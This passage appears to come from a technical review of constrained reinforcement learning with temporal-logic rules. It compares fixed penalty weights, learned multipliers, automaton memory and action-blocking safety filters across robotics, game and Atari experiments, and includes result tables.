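The policy switches from ignoring the formula to following it at a weight somewhere between 200 and 300, and the task reward drops by almost half. Raising the weight further makes little difference. The main results list a task reward of 45.3 at the same weight of 400, so the small gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

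Following the formula probably gives a higher score even at weights below the switch. At a weight of 200, the policy from the third row would score about 37 + 2 × 200 = 437. The policy that training found scores 69.6 plus partial credit for less than one completed path, so less than 270. The comparison is rough because it uses undiscounted results from runs longer than those in training, but it suggests that a better policy existed at 200 and that PPO got stuck before finding it. The paper's exact-penalty theorem can't rule this out, because it concerns only the best policy for a given weight.

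Training CyclER on the task reward as well as the formula improved the final policy. Policies trained on both made 2.0 visits and collected a task reward of 45.3, compared with 2.2 visits and 27.4 for policies trained on the formula alone.

None of these tests compares a constraint with a penalty, because every method used a fixed weight. Ikemoto and Ushio's 2022 study used a learned multiplier but had no fixed-penalty baseline. An experiment could isolate the difference by using CyclER's reward and the same augmented state throughout, and comparing the best fixed weight with a multiplier that adapts to a threshold.

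### Learned multipliers against fixed penalties

Such comparisons are easier to find for requirements written without temporal logic. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) describes a team of agents that must extract all the data from their surroundings and then move to their final locations, which resembles an "eventually" formula. The agents learned with PPO in three ways, with 30 training runs for each. The final policies averaged 18.1 steps with a learned multiplier, 27.8 with no penalty for failing the final condition, and 105.8 with a large fixed penalty. Failed attempts counted as the maximum number of steps.

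The learning algorithm was the same throughout, so the result can be attributed to the penalty. However, the comparison included only a large fixed penalty. The result shows that a badly chosen penalty can be worse than none, but a moderate fixed penalty might have matched the multiplier.

A systematic search over weights appears in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), which later became chapter 7 of a thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024). The work took place at the games company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty weights for each requirement,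 from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination:

| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well on the main task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well on the main task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well on the main task |

Roy and colleagues then trained SAC with a learned multiplier for each requirement. When trained with any one of five requirements, the character met it and learned to reach the goal. When trained with all five at once, it met them but never learned to reach the goal.

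The failure came partly from how the method scales the multipliers. To stop any of them from growing without limit, it computes them as shares of a fixed total:

λ_k = e^{z_k} / ( e^{a₀} + e^{z₁} + … + e^{z_K} )

Training adjusts z_k, a₀ is constant, and the task reward gets the remaining share. If a₀ = 0 and all five requirements have z = 3, that share is only about 1%. The character can then settle into a behaviour that meets every requirement but makes no progress toward the goal, because any attempt to reach the goal at first breaks one of the requirements.

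The remedy was to add a requirement that the character reach its goal in 99% of runs. It then learned to meet all the requirements. Training was faster still when the task reward, which is given for each step towards the goal, could use the success requirement's multiplier. In the example, a sixth requirement with z = 3 would raise the task's share from 1% to about 17%. With this version, a character in a larger game world learned to navigate under four requirements, though training took up to 50 million steps.

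These results support learned multipliers, but 343 failures against one success is weaker evidence than it looks. Each run in the search lasted 3 million steps, while the runs with five requirements lasted 10 million. The successful method also had the success requirement, which the fixed-weight runs lacked. When the researchers left it out, adapting the weights was not enough.

The requirements also differ from temporal-logic constraints because they limit the share of steps on which something happens. A character that spends 10 of its 1,000 steps in lava in every run meets the 99% requirement but always violates G ¬lava. Each requirement depends only on the current state and action, so the experiments provide no evidence about memory.

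### What the automaton's state adds

An experiment that tests the effect of memory must keep the constraint and the training method the same and change only what the policy observes. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) makes a comparison of this kind. It describes forbidden behaviour with regular expressions, which are patterns over sequences of symbols, and turns each pattern into an automaton. For example, a designer might forbid "left, right, left, right" to stop a robot from dithering. The automaton's state shows whether this pattern is about to be completed, which cannot be determined from the current action alone.

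One study trained PPO with a learned multiplier in 12 Safety Gym environments, with and without the automaton's state among the policy's inputs. Including the state reduced the total cost during training in 11 of the 12. When the robot had to push a box past hazards, it reduced final violations from 50% to 4% of the unconstrained level, but also reduced the return from 69% to 55%.

In six environments, half of the total, the policy with the automaton's state had both a higher return and a lower cost during training. If we instead measure cost by violations at the end of training, this is true in four environments.

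Memory probably does not explain these gains, because contact with a hazard in Safety Gym depends only on the present. The automaton tracked the distance to the nearest hazard on a ten-point scale, but the robot's sensors already measured this distance. The gains may therefore have come from presenting this information in a simpler form.

A test on a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, used a pattern that does need memory. Each joint had to avoid dithering, and PPO trained with fixed penalties in 2019:

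| Penalty weight | Automaton's state included? | Reward per run | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1,555 | 82.8 |
| 0 | Yes | 1,459 | 80.6 |
| 1 | Yes | 2,055 | 73.1 |
| 10 | Yes | 2,524 | 62.3 |
| 100 | Yes | 1,495 | 43.3 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 639 | 16.7 |

Adding memory without a penalty had almost no effect, as expected, since the policy had no reason to avoid the pattern. The table doesn't include a penalty without memory, which would show whether the policy needed the automaton's state to respond to the penalty. A moderate penalty can also improve the main task, perhaps because dithering wastes effort. Unlike CyclER's weight, this penalty weight changes behaviour gradually, because the robot dithers dozens of times per run and can reduce its violations a few at a time.

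This difference may also explain why more frequent feedback helped less here. Quint and colleagues tried shaping the cost with a potential that rises as a violation gets nearer:

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps from q to a violation / baseline)

With a baseline of 40 steps, an automaton state that usually leads to a violation after 40 steps has a potential of 0.5, and one that usually does so after 10 steps has a potential of 0.84. Moving to the riskier state adds to the cost, and moving back subtracts what was added. In Safety Gym, this shaping improved the return for a given cost only when the penalty weight was small. In Atari, the setting with the fewest violations used shaping in only three of the eight combinations of game and rule tested. An untrained agent breaks such rules constantly, so it can learn a lot even from the unshaped cost. In CyclER's tasks, by contrast, an untrained robot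 almost never earns the unshaped reward.

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with temporal-logic costs against PPO with a multiplier but no automaton. In a navigation task with coloured zones, the version without an automaton earned more reward, 23.2 against 17.9, but accumulated a violation cost of 57. Its multiplier ended at zero, which suggests that training never penalised it for those violations. If so, the test compares a policy trained under the rules with one trained without them, and memory is only part of the difference.

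The driving simulations included versions that penalised collisions alone. The best of these completed 27% of its routes, with a collision rate of 0.19. With the full set of temporal rules, the completion rate was 24% and the collision rate 0.17 under the looser cost limit, compared with 8% and 0.14 under the stricter one. These differences don't show that temporal rules helped, because there were only three random seeds and the completion rate had standard deviations of up to 0.30.

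### Ruling out actions instead of weighting them

Some methods block unacceptable actions regardless of reward, so they need no penalty weight. Quint and colleagues tested this in Atari games in 2019. If the agent's preferred action would complete a forbidden pattern, the agent took its next-best action instead. This eliminated violations. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent blocked from dithering scored 2,285 points, compared with 1,609 for the fixed penalty that reduced violations most. In Breakout, where the rule was to keep the paddle near the ball, the agent scored 218 with blocking and 315 with a penalty, although the penalised agent still broke the rule on 6% of steps.

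Blocking worked because these rules always left some action available. However, if the wheeled robot is driving towards the obstacle at speed, it may have no safe action left by the time a one-step check detects the danger.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares blocking unsafe actions with using a learned multiplier, for controllers that also choose how long to wait before their next update. With a safety check that predicted the result of each action and overrode unsafe ones, there were no violations. When a learned multiplier replaced the check, the final policies had a violation rate of 59% on a simulated drone and 43% on a pendulum. The standard deviation on the pendulum was 49 percentage points, so some training runs must have failed almost completely while others hardly failed at all. A learned multiplier therefore does not guarantee a reliable policy, even for constraints that a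 one-step prediction can check.

Manganaris and colleagues learn the filter instead of assuming a model that can predict violations. Their safety critic predicts the lowest future robustness, and the robot chooses only among actions that the critic rates as safe. Their method, automaton constrained Q-learning, is value-based, so the policy comes directly from the critics, without a separate actor.

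The method also learns from failed attempts through hindsight experience replay. Suppose a robot sets out for (4, 4) and ends up at (2, 1). The program stores the run a second time as a successful attempt to reach (2, 1). Because the state includes the current subgoal, the critic can use both versions, and it gradually learns how to reach any position.

In 2025 the researchers tested it on a point mass, a drone and the four-legged robot Ant. One baseline trained a separate policy for each subgoal, with a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step. The other used a reward machine with shaped rewards, and ended the run after a violation. These are the success rates, averaged over the three robots:

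| Task | Automaton constrained Q-learning | Separate policies with a penalty | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in order | 94% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Reach two goals in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| Reach a goal, always avoiding a region | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| Keep visiting two goals, always avoiding a region | 74% | 0% | 0% |

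For the last task, a run counted as a success if it completed at least one round and stayed safe.

The two baselines failed in different ways. The separate policies matched the new method when there was no region to avoid but almost always failed when there was one, which suggests that the penalty was the problem. But the penalty weight of 1,000 came from an earlier implementation, so a better weight might have helped. The reward machine did badly even without a region to avoid, so its main difficulty was reaching the goals.

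Two further tests changed one component at a time. Removing hindsight replay lowered the success rate from 91.5% to 12.9% across the tasks that end. The automaton, the memory and the safety critic stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that frequent feedback helps.

The other test replaced the prediction of the lowest future robustness with the usual discounted sum of future costs. On tasks with a region to avoid, success fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits. (The main results imply about 87% for the full method on the same tasks, so the two sets of figures evidently come from different runs.) Both versions filtered actions without using a multiplier, so the drop reflects how the critic represents safety. Most multiplier methods also constrain a sum of costs, but they enforce the constraint through a weight in the policy's objective, which this test did not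 include.
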